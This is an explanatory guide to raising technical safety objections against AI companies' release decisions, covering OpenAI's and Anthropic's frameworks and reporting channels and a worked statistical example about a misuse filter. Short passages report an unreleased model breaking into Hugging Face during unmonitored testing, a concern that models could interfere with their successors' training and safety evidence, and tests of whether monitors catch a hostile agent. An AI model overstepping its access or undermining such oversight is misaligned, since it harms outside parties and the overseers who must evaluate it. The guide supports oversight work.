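# Raising a technical safety objection to an AI company's release decision, and what happens next

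## Who decides on a release, and what counts as a technical objection

A technical safety objection is a specific, checkable claim that the evidence, tests or safeguards behind a company's decision to release an AI model do not support that decision. It may come from an engineer who ran the tests, a contractor or outside evaluator, or a researcher who has only read the published results. The companies discussed here are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. They make their own release decisions, largely under rules they wrote. An objector therefore needs to know exactly what the company is deciding, which documents it is relying on, and who can change the decision.

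### What the company decides

A release decision, or deployment decision, is a decision to make a model available to people who could not use it before. Those people may be customers at large (a general release), partners the company has picked (a limited release), or the company's own staff, who use the model in their daily work. People outside the company may not hear about a release to staff.

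The risks of internal use are easy to underrate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, each with its own precautions. During research, the model runs in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the post, once the model is deployed internally, employees can connect it to the wider internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure, which increases the risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) raises a related concern that a model used heavily inside an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

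A new release decision can also concern an existing model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to reassess a model when it changes the conditions of use so much that its earlier reports no longer apply, for instance by letting customers retrain the model or by publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can use to run a copy).

Some of the danger comes before release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing, and that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because staff had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing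 any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. If that becomes practice, objectors will have a formal decision to contest well before launch.

### The papers behind the decision

The rules are in a safety framework, a company's published account of which model capabilities require which safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm from a model, such as filtering its answers, limiting who gets access, or monitoring its use.

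OpenAI's framework defines two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model is High in biology and chemistry, for example, if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Before release, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified what would meet the Critical standard.

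Staff first run automated tests and put the results into a Capabilities Report. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company, reads the report and can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by experts. If the model is over the threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways this deployment could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and how much risk remains.

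OpenAI describes the decision on whether a threshold has been met as a holistic judgment based on all the evidence. An objector who proves that a score is wrong therefore still has to show that the decision depended on it.

A company publishes a system card with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which go further because the company must explain in them why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. These appear every three to six months rather than with each model, so the latest one may not cover a new model on the day of its release. In that case, Anthropic promises a separate analysis only if it judges the new model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.

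The word "framework" is also ambiguous, because OpenAI has two. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The harms it covers include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A release could therefore comply with one and breach the other, so nobody can check the claim that "OpenAI broke its safety framework" until it specifies which one. Anthropic also handles statutory definitions in separate compliance documents.

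### Who recommends, who decides, who can overrule

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and leadership decides. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to go ahead and whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, and OpenAI states explicitly that the advisers have no power to "filibuster". An objector who convinces the group therefore gains its recommendation, but leadership can still go ahead with the launch.

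The board sits above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when they let the company become a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). Under one of them, directors deciding safety and security questions may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders. That ought to help an objector whose opponents are worried about the cost of delay, though the duty falls on directors, and the chief executive decides first.

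This chain may not last. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include no replacement, so this section describes version 2, from April 2025.

Anthropic has no advisory group of this kind. Its specialists draft the Risk Report and collect criticism of it from inside the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees who can choose some of the board's members, receive the decision, the report and the internal feedback only afterwards. Criticism that an employee offers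 during drafting is therefore supposed to reach the board and the Trust without anyone filing a complaint.

The board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report themselves when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to a danger that other companies' models already pose. Otherwise they hear of the decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could have required board approval before it deploys any model above a certain capability. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, has no such requirement. In April, Anthropic (2026) gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers.

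The Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployments, decides what the policy means, and also receives reports that the company has broken it, although staff can take such a report to someone else.

Google DeepMind is less specific about who decides. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of the company's critical capability levels needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The company releases the model only after a governance body has found the case adequate. For some levels, the same requirement applies to large-scale internal use. The February 2025 version gave examples of such bodies, including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council, but did not assign particular decisions to particular councils. An outsider cannot tell from these descriptions who approves a release, and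 an objector at Google would have to ask.

### What makes an objection technical

Anthropic's public history of its policy gives good examples, listing where the company fell short in the first year. Some capability tests left out basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as having it reason step by step, or sampling many answers and keeping the best. The tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. One round of testing finished three days late. Anthropic concluded that none of this posed more than minimal risk.

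Suppose an employee had objected before a release that the tests omitted these techniques, so the scores the release depended on understated what a determined user could get out of the model. Someone with access could check this by running the tests again with the techniques included. The lateness of the other tests is just as easy to verify, but it proves a breach of the rules and is almost no evidence of whether the model is dangerous. Either objection can be worth raising, as long as the objector is clear about which kind it is.

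A misconduct report concerns what a person did. If an engineer reports that a manager deleted failed test runs before the Capabilities Report went to the Safety Advisory Group, the company needs an investigator who can look at logs and question people. The same facts may also be grounds for a technical objection, because a report with missing runs no longer supports its conclusion. The engineer can raise that objection without proving what the manager intended.

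People can also agree on every measurement and still disagree about acceptable risk. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. It then dropped this, arguing that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and everyone ends up less safe. Williams and Freund largely accepted this reasoning and came to a more favourable view overall, but they replied that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. No test could settle this disagreement. A reviewer can check little more than whether the people with the authority to make such a judgement made it.

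Public protest and resignation are also different from technical objections. When Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, he wrote publicly that safety had lost out to products. A statement like this may rest on detailed technical knowledge and change more than a memo would, but it does not ask a question about a particular release of someone who has to answer it.

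The hardest distinction to draw is between technical claims and judgements of risk. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When the company's own finding is partly subjective, a reviewer may have nothing firm against which to test the objection that the model has crossed the threshold, even though that objection looks technical.

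Under Anthropic's current policy, more disputes depend on judgment rather than on whether a specific requirement was met. Earlier versions listed the safeguards required at particular capability levels, so an objector could point to a missing one. For future capabilities, the company now asks for a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. In most cases it presents even this as a recommendation for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. A release that falls short of the recommendation may well be unwise without breaking any commitment.

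### Who might object, and what they can see

Employees see the most evidence, but not all of it. At OpenAI they may request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. At Anthropic all staff with ordinary clearance get a Risk Report with minimal redactions, and at least 200 people get the full text. Before July 2026, everyone with ordinary clearance was supposed to get the full text. Anthropic attributed the change to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. The change is reasonable for security, but it means most employees can no longer be sure they have read all the evidence behind a decision they doubt.

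Outside staff, people who work on a company's models but have another employer, differ widely in how much they can see. A contractor who writes test questions may see little beyond the questions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* described much broader access, which OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI models. Depending on the evaluation, they can get intermediate versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible. Apollo's access includes some unreleased models and records of cases where OpenAI intervened. This is more than many employees see, though each evaluator gets access only for the question it is studying.

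An outside reviewer of an Anthropic Risk Report receives a nearly unredacted copy and may publish disagreements, as long as they reveal no confidential information. The copy currently arrives within a week of the report going to the board and the Trust, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it.

An independent researcher works from the system card, the public version of any Risk Report and the released model. With these, the researcher can catch a contradiction between the card and the company's framework, or a safeguard that fails in ordinary use, but usually can't repeat the capability tests. OpenAI, for example, runs those tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests, while customers get a version that does refuse them. Independent researchers also have no access to models used only inside the company.

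Members of the public have the same documents, plus their own experience with the product. OpenAI counts support tickets and user feedback among the ways it learns of possible safety incidents, so a user's report can lead to an inquiry. But the user will rarely know which test or safeguard the report calls into question.

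## How to write an objection that a reviewer can decide

Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which sets out how people working for the company can report problems, the goal of reviewing a safety concern is to find out whether the right people made the decision with sufficient information. The reviewer therefore needs to know which decision the objector means and what information the decision-makers lacked.

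In this invented example, a company plans to release a model to the public on 20 March. The model can provide dangerous biological information, so the company has added a filter that blocks harmful requests. In its safeguards report, the company claims that the filter fails in under 1% of attacks, citing 100 attacks by testers, none of which got through. An engineer on the testing team thinks 100 attacks are too few.

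### The parts of an objection

The engineer should start by naming the decision and the person who will approve it. Here, the decision is the general release on 20 March with this version of the filter. "We are releasing unsafe models" doesn't identify a decision that anyone could reverse. A limited release to a few vetted partners would be a different decision, and the same 100 trials might be enough to support it.

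The engineer should next quote, word for word, the rule or claim that the decision conflicts with, and cite the document, version and page. They should also show where the case for approval relies on the 1% figure.

The evidence has to be complete enough for someone else to repeat the work. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, written for people who report security flaws, is a good model. Anthropic asks for the type and severity of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, scripts or recordings that demonstrate it, the possible impact and any recommended fix. It also asks for only one flaw per report. This is sensible for objections too, because a weak complaint can discredit a strong one in the same report. Anthropic separately asks its staff to leave protected technical details out of reports of concerns, so an internal objection may have to cite a file instead of copying from it.

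Evidence from tests should include exact counts and what they count. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of Anthropic's report on its older model Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, so a reader can't work out how often a single response was harmful. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. An outsider may therefore first have to ask for the counts.

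The objector then describes the likely harm by stating who could do what if the objection is right. In the invented case, a person with no training in biology might get past the filter and obtain instructions that the company itself considers dangerous.

The engineer should be just as clear about the uncertainty. The tests don't rule out that the filter fails more than 1% of the time, but nobody has shown that it does. Claiming more would make the objection easy for the company to rebut.

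The objection should request an action the approver can order, such as more trials, a corrected claim, a smaller release or a delay. The date should be the last day on which the company can still take that action. If the approval meeting is on 16 March and the extra trials take four days, the company needs to start by 12 March. Objectors may have to set this date themselves. For example, OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 calendar days, but it lists no such times for safety concerns.

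Finally, the engineer should name a finding that would lead them to withdraw the objection. This gives the company a way to resolve it and helps the engineer check their own reasoning. An engineer who can't think of such a finding probably disagrees with the company about how much risk to accept, and more testing won't settle that.

### What technical review can settle

The engineer's complaint could take several forms, and a reviewer would handle each one differently.

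| Objection to | Invented example | Can technical review settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The logs record two successful attacks, but the report lists none. | Yes, by checking the logs. |
| A test method | The automatic grader misses partial instructions. | Usually, by having experts regrade a sample of answers. |
| An inference | The counts are right, but 100 clean trials do not support "under 1%". | Yes, once people agree what counts as a trial and how confident they need to be. |
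| Compliance with the framework | The framework requires tests of the final filter, and testers used an earlier version. | Partly. Reviewers can establish what the testers did, but someone with authority has to interpret the framework. |
| Acceptance of a known risk | Everyone agrees that the filter fails 1% of the time, and the engineer thinks that is too often. | No. Reviewers can check only that the right person accepted the risk, using accurate figures. |

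People easily mistake one of these for another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, imagine a study in which a new way of attacking a model succeeds 65% of the time and an older one 40%. Those numbers describe what happened in the study. The claim that the new attack works better in general is an inference about attacks that nobody ran. Calling it superior also assumes that the success rate measures what people care about. The grader is another source of error, because it is often another AI model or a simple text search that only approximates the company's definition of a harmful answer.

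An objection to the test method can matter even when the results were counted correctly. If the testers' attacks rarely work against a model with no filter, 100 failed attacks are almost no evidence that the filter works. Kaur proposes a positive control, which means running the same attacks on a model known to have the dangerous capability and reporting how often they succeed. The attacks also need to fail against acceptably safe models. In Kaur's illustration, an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones. One failure by that campaign against a new model is stronger evidence of safety than five failures by a campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 85% of the time against acceptable ones.

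The number of trials needed depends partly on a judgment about risk. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the regulator starts out thinking that failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, telling them apart takes 915 trials without a failure. Telling 0.1% from 0.05% takes 9,204. A reviewer can do this calculation, but someone with authority has to decide how much worse an unsafe release is than an unnecessary delay.

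At OpenAI, reviewers may conclude that a concern is about a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have made or are making. They seem especially likely to conclude this when the objection is to a risk the company has accepted. If part of the disagreement is about a fact or an inference, the objector should separate that part and put it first.

### What 100 clean trials show

Suppose the filter fails with probability p on each attack, and one attack's result has no effect on the next. The chance of no failures in 100 attacks is then (1 − p)^100. At p = 1%, this is about 37%, so a filter at the company's limit would pass the test more than a third of the time.

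The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate at which a clean run of 100 trials would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)^100 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 2.95%. The company can therefore claim "under 3%" with 95% confidence, but to claim "under 1%" it would need about 299 clean trials, since 0.99^299 is just below 0.05. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same bound, a shortcut that Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

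An attacker can also try again. At 2.95% per attempt, 20 independent attempts give about a 45% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9705^20). Even at the 1% the company claims, the chance is about 18%. An approver who reads "under 1%" may not realise how much repeated attempts raise the risk.

The engineer's first draft reads, "The filter fails in 2.95% of attacks, so anyone who tries 20 times has a 45% chance of getting dangerous instructions. We must stop the release." The company can reply that 2.95% is an upper bound and the real rate could be far lower, and it has other good replies too.

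One reply is that the trials are not independent, which is partly a problem for the company. If testers wrote ten variants of each of ten templates, and results within a template were only slightly correlated (0.1), the 100 trials are equivalent to about 53 independent ones by Kaur's formula, so the true bound is higher than 2.95%. If instead one expert made 100 attempts, each building on the last, Kaur would count all 100 as a single trial.

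But the reply also weakens the 45% figure. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses the simple formula when each attempt is a new, randomly chosen request. When an attacker keeps retrying one request, the chance of success follows a different curve, because some requests are much harder to get past a filter than others. In the extreme case, 2.95% of requests always get through and the rest never do, so twenty attempts at one request still have only a 2.95% chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than either calculation suggests.

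The company can also point to its other safeguards. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), the developer adjusts the results of its test attacks to account for measures it assessed separately, such as banning accounts. If the company bans an attacker after five attempts, the 45% falls to about 14%. This is probably the company's best reply, as long as someone has measured how quickly bans happen and how easily a banned person can open a new account.

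The company might also argue that the test was harsher than real use because experts attacked the filter in ways that customers never would. That may be true of most customers, but the company made its claim about attacks. Kaur compared two public sets of test prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that they differed markedly. The comparison doesn't show how close the test prompts are to real attacks, because Kaur knew of no large public collection of those. A clean result on one set of prompts doesn't limit how often the filter could fail on another, unless someone can justify the link between them. The company therefore has to explain why its test was harsher, and the engineer can't assume that it was easier.

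A revised version of the invented objection takes these replies into account:

> I object to the general release on 20 March, which the chief safety officer will consider on 16 March. On page 12 of the safeguards report, version 3, we claim that the biology filter fails in under 1% of attacks, and the case for approval relies on this figure. Testers ran 100 attacks and none succeeded. If the attacks were independent, this supports a 95% upper bound of 2.95%, but they came from ten templates, so the real bound is probably higher. The logs and my calculation are in the evaluation folder. I do not know whether the filter fails more than 1% of the time. At the 2.95% bound, someone making 20 independent attempts would get through at least once about 45% of the time, and someone making five about 14%. A successful attack could give an untrained person instructions that we consider dangerous. Account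 bans may keep attackers to a small number of attempts, but I can find no measurement of this. If our test was harsher than real attacks, the report should explain how we know. By 12 March, please either start 299 new attacks, written independently of one another, or change the claim to "no failures in 100 related trials" and ask the chief safety officer to decide on that basis. Either way, please report how many attempts people make before we ban them. I will withdraw the objection to the 1% claim if all 299 attacks fail.

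The company should set the number of trials before it starts, because adding more after a failure until the rate looks acceptable makes the result less reliable. It might reasonably ask for a larger test, since even a filter with a true failure rate of 0.1% would let through at least one of 299 attacks about a quarter of the time. A test of 473 attacks that allows one successful attack supports the same 1% claim, and that filter would pass it about 92% of the time.

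If the company corrects the claim and the chief safety officer approves the release anyway, the engineer's technical objection has succeeded, and the remaining disagreement is about acceptable risk.

### Asking outside experts without revealing secrets

An objector may want another expert's view before filing but can't show an outsider the company's test results. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit project hosted by the German organisation Whistleblower Netzwerk, runs a free service for this. The group, then called OAISIS, announced the service as a way to get expert opinions without revealing one's identity (OAISIS, 2024).

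Users of AIWI's *Third Opinion* write a question that contains no confidential information and submit it through Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from. They should use a private device. AIWI doesn't keep users' email addresses, so users have to log back in to check for replies. Staff refine the question with the user, normally on an anonymous call, and then look for suitable experts, including any the user suggests. The experts agree to confidentiality before they see the question. AIWI relays their answers and any follow-up questions. It deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

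AIWI illustrates this with an invented employee, Tom, whose company doesn't publish its model evaluations. He first asks whether his lab should publish them. Staff help him turn this into questions about when a lab should publish evaluations and what other leading labs have done. He can then apply the experts' answers to facts he hasn't shared with them. AIWI suggests rewriting a question if a well-informed colleague who saw it could guess where it came from.

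The engineer in the earlier example should not ask an outside expert, "Are 100 trials enough for the biology filter on a model launching on 20 March?" It would be safer to ask, "What evidence would you want before believing that a misuse filter fails in under 1% of attacks? How far should account bans change your answer?" A statistics textbook can answer much of the question about evidence, but an outside expert is more likely to add something on account bans, because that answer depends on experience with real attackers. Without the details of the release, experts can explain what good evidence would look like but can't confirm that this release lacks it.

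AIWI does not guarantee that it will find an expert, that the answer will be correct or that the user will stay anonymous. In *Launching Third Opinion*, the founders acknowledged that a court might force them to hand over conversations they had not yet deleted. They also stressed that the service is not a whistleblowing channel. If people are still worried after getting their answers, AIWI offers to find organisations that can advise them on the confidential facts under legal privilege.

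### How good concerns become failed objections

Experts can take several weeks to answer, so an engineer who learns of the 100 trials on 5 March and waits for their replies could easily miss the meeting on 16 March. It would be better to file the objection straight away, state what is still uncertain, and send the experts' reasoning later. After the launch, the company can no longer test the filter before customers use it, so the objector would have to ask it to correct its claim or restrict access instead.

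Vague objections fail because the reviewer has nothing to check. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague, and a safety concern like "the testing was rushed" has the same weakness. An engineer could identify the test that the team shortened, the number of trials it had planned and the claim that depends on them. The first version of an objection may also be the only one that gets a full review. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI describes no way for the person who raised a concern to appeal the outcome.

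An objection can fail despite good evidence if it misreads the company's framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a table of safeguards and ways to test them, including having testers train a hostile AI agent to see whether monitors catch it. OpenAI introduces the table as "possible examples" that it "could consider", so it would break no rule by skipping this test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises this as a weakness. Anthropic's policy lists its recommendations for the whole industry together with its own plans, and an objector could mistake one for the other. A framework's wording can also be open to dispute, as it was in the 2026 argument over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

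An objector using OpenAI's table would do better to rely on the actual requirement that a High model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The missing test then becomes part of the evidence, and the objector has to explain what it would have revealed and why the tests OpenAI did run can't provide that information.

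## How employees can object inside the company

The engineer in the invented example has written an objection to the 1% claim and has until the approval meeting on 16 March, eleven days away. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published rules on what an employee in this position can do. Both companies' rules are recent, and OpenAI published its rules after a public fight over whether its staff could criticise the company.

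### The 2024 letter

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, even though refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

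They asked AI companies to make four promises:

- not to make or enforce agreements that ban criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested financial benefits;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise;
- to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can also raise concerns publicly if they protect trade secrets;
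- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The demand for an anonymous process matters most for a technical objection, because the process would have a qualified person from outside the company read the objection.

OpenAI published its first policy on raising concerns that October, and Anthropic published one in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits Anthropic with acting without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That is a little generous, since California's SB 53, which requires an anonymous internal channel, took effect in January 2026.

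### The objection at OpenAI

Suppose the engineer's company used OpenAI's policy of 12 January 2026. OpenAI wants staff to discuss safety concerns in the ordinary course of work first, for instance during a launch review, because resolving them can require a lot of context. The engineer would start with whoever wrote the safeguards report and then go to a manager, who has a duty to escalate the matter promptly. The dispute might end there, without anyone filing a formal objection, if the report's author changes "under 1%" to "no failures in 100 related trials".

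If that fails, the engineer can go to the Compliance team, either directly or through the Integrity Line, a hotline OpenAI has run since April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). Staff don't have to exhaust normal discussion first. The hotline accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance exchange messages with the sender. OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would identify the sender.

If the engineer has already argued in a launch meeting that 100 attacks are too few, an anonymous report may not hide their identity, because everyone who was there can guess who wrote it. Anyone who wants to stay anonymous has to decide that before starting the open discussion that OpenAI recommends.

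Compliance tracks the concern and reviews it with "relevant subject matter experts". AIWI noted that OpenAI doesn't make clear whether these experts come from inside or outside the company. If the concern is about a specialised filter, the team that ran the disputed test may know the most about it. OpenAI confirms there is no conflict of interest before it assigns a misconduct report, but it describes no such check for safety concerns.

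The reviewers can then conclude that the right people are already handling the concern, or pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy has no criteria for when a concern must go to the board committee.

OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation". In a misconduct case, an investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved, tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy, and reports the findings to a manager. A safety review aims only to get sufficient information to the right decision-makers, so it could end without anyone ruling on whether 100 trials support the 1% claim. The reviewers might find nothing left to do if the chief safety officer went ahead knowing that the attacks came from ten templates, but they would have a clear reason to step in if the officer thought the 100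 attacks were independent.

OpenAI's two-day and 30-day time limits apply only to misconduct reports. The same goes for a check that OpenAI may make 30 to 45 days after certain cases close, to see whether anyone has retaliated against the reporter. AIWI counted the time limits among the policy's most important improvements, but they don't cover the kind of concern that AIWI was set up to help with. Even if they did, they wouldn't help the engineer much, because 30 days from 5 March is 4 April, about two weeks after the launch. The new trials take four days, so the engineer's report has to ask for them to start by 12 March for the results to be ready for the approval meeting on 16 March. The engineer should also send the same objection to the chief safety officer, unless staying anonymous matters more.

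OpenAI may treat a breach of its rules as either a safety concern or misconduct, depending on intent. It lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, and intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An engineer with reason to believe that a colleague wrote "under 1%" knowing the tests did not support it could ask for an investigation, which has deadlines. An engineer who thinks the colleague made an honest statistical mistake gets the informal review, even though the filter poses the same risk in both cases.

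This gives objectors a reason to allege intent, but they should not do so without evidence. Intent is much harder to prove than a miscounted trial, and OpenAI does not protect people who knowingly make false or misleading reports. Someone with grounds to allege both an error and intent would do better to file two separate complaints, so that the company can correct the figure without first deciding whether anybody lied.

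### The objection at Anthropic

Anthropic's reporting policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic released the current version of the reporting policy to staff in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. The update added more ways to report and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. An informal inquiry doesn't start an investigation, so it suits someone who is unsure of the rules and has time. The engineer, who has a meeting on 16 March, would need to file a formal report soon after inquiring.

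The engineer first has to find a rule that the release would break, which is harder than it was at OpenAI. Nothing in the RSP requires a filter to fail in under 1% of attacks. The closest commitment covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For these, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it built to catch dangerous requests and answers. The engineer could report that 100 related attacks do not show that the new filter is that robust.

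An employee could cite other passages in the RSP, but those objections would probably fail. Anthropic recommends a "strong argument" against catastrophic risk but does not guarantee that it will provide one, so a weak argument may not count as noncompliance. It does promise either to follow the safeguards described in its Risk Reports or to track and report noteworthy changes. If the last report had described testing every new filter with 300 independent attacks, a test with 100 would depart from it. But Anthropic could still keep its promise by disclosing the change in the next report, months after the launch.

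Employees can file a formal report by email or through an anonymous hotline, which AIWI identified as NAVEX, a commercial reporting service. By default, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a post Jared Kaplan held in December 2025, investigates the report. The same officer approves deployments, and so could be asked to investigate a release that they are about to approve or have already approved.

The engineer can choose a different recipient. Anthropic promises that the options will include at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer, and a board member if the report is about the officer's own conduct. The engineer's report may not qualify for the board member, because before the approval meeting it concerns a claim that other people wrote. After the meeting, the engineer could argue that the officer approved a release on evidence that broke the policy, but by then the report has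 lost most of its value. The other executive has less at stake in the approval, but may know less about filters and have to rely on the officer's staff for the analysis.

Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, take corrective action if the report is substantiated, and document both the report and the findings. The board gets a quarterly update on reports, including those the investigator rejected. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company must promptly notify the board and may also tell the public.

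The quarterly update is probably too slow to affect a particular launch, but it lets the board notice if the officer keeps rejecting reports about releases that the officer approved. The prompt notice has a different weakness, because it requires the investigator to agree first that the report is right and the risk is material.

Anthropic asks staff to leave protected technical details out of their reports. This engineer can do that easily, because the objection needs only the number of attacks, the number of templates and the page of the safeguards report. A colleague who believed that the automatic grader was failing to catch partial instructions for making a pathogen would have more difficulty, since those instructions are the evidence. The colleague would have to name the file and ask for a reviewer who is allowed to open it. Leaving out the details is sensible when reports pass through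 an outside company's software, but it makes a quick answer less likely.

An employee whose objection doesn't involve an RSP violation has to use a channel other than the anonymous one for reporting those violations. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* also lists an emergency system for incidents involving harmful use of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. AIWI found that Anthropic had policies for other kinds of violation but had not made them public. It is therefore unclear to outsiders whether Anthropic has to answer an employee who posts in the forum that a test was badly designed.

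Employees who can read the full Risk Report can also object that the public version leaves out information a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the overall risk. Anthropic must get an outside review if the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust agrees, and the report covers a model capable enough to automate AI research under the RSP's definition. The review could expose a bad risk assessment, but it can come after the release.

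### How the two procedures compare

The table covers a safety concern at OpenAI and a report of noncompliance under version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP. None of the five changes Anthropic listed when it issued that version in July 2026 altered the reporting rules.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any good-faith concern that its technology could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the RSP |
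| Investigator | Compliance and subject experts, in a review that is not a formal investigation | The Responsible Scaling Officer by default, or another recipient |
| Independence | No stated conflict check for safety concerns | The officer also approves deployments; a board member receives reports about the officer's conduct |
| Deadline | None stated | "Promptly", with no number of days |
| Written answer | Notice that the review has ended; no promise of written reasons | A record of the findings; no promise in the RSP to give the reporter a copy |
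| Appeal | None stated | None stated in the RSP |
| Board notice | If reviewers refer the concern to the board committee | Quarterly for all reports; promptly for substantiated material risks |
| Power to delay a release | None for the reviewers; leadership or the board can act | Filing does not pause a release; the officer can withhold approval |

The engineer's objection clearly qualifies for review at OpenAI, but at Anthropic that would depend on how the RSP's requirements are interpreted. If it did qualify, Anthropic would have to investigate it and include it in the next update to the board. The most serious problem for objections to a release is that reviewers at both companies lack the power to delay it, so even a careful review could finish after customers have the model.

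Both companies have met some of the letter's requests. Both accept anonymous reports. Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly, and any non-disparagement clause it does use can't forbid people to reveal that the clause exists. But neither company's procedure lets employees report anonymously to an independent organisation with technical expertise.

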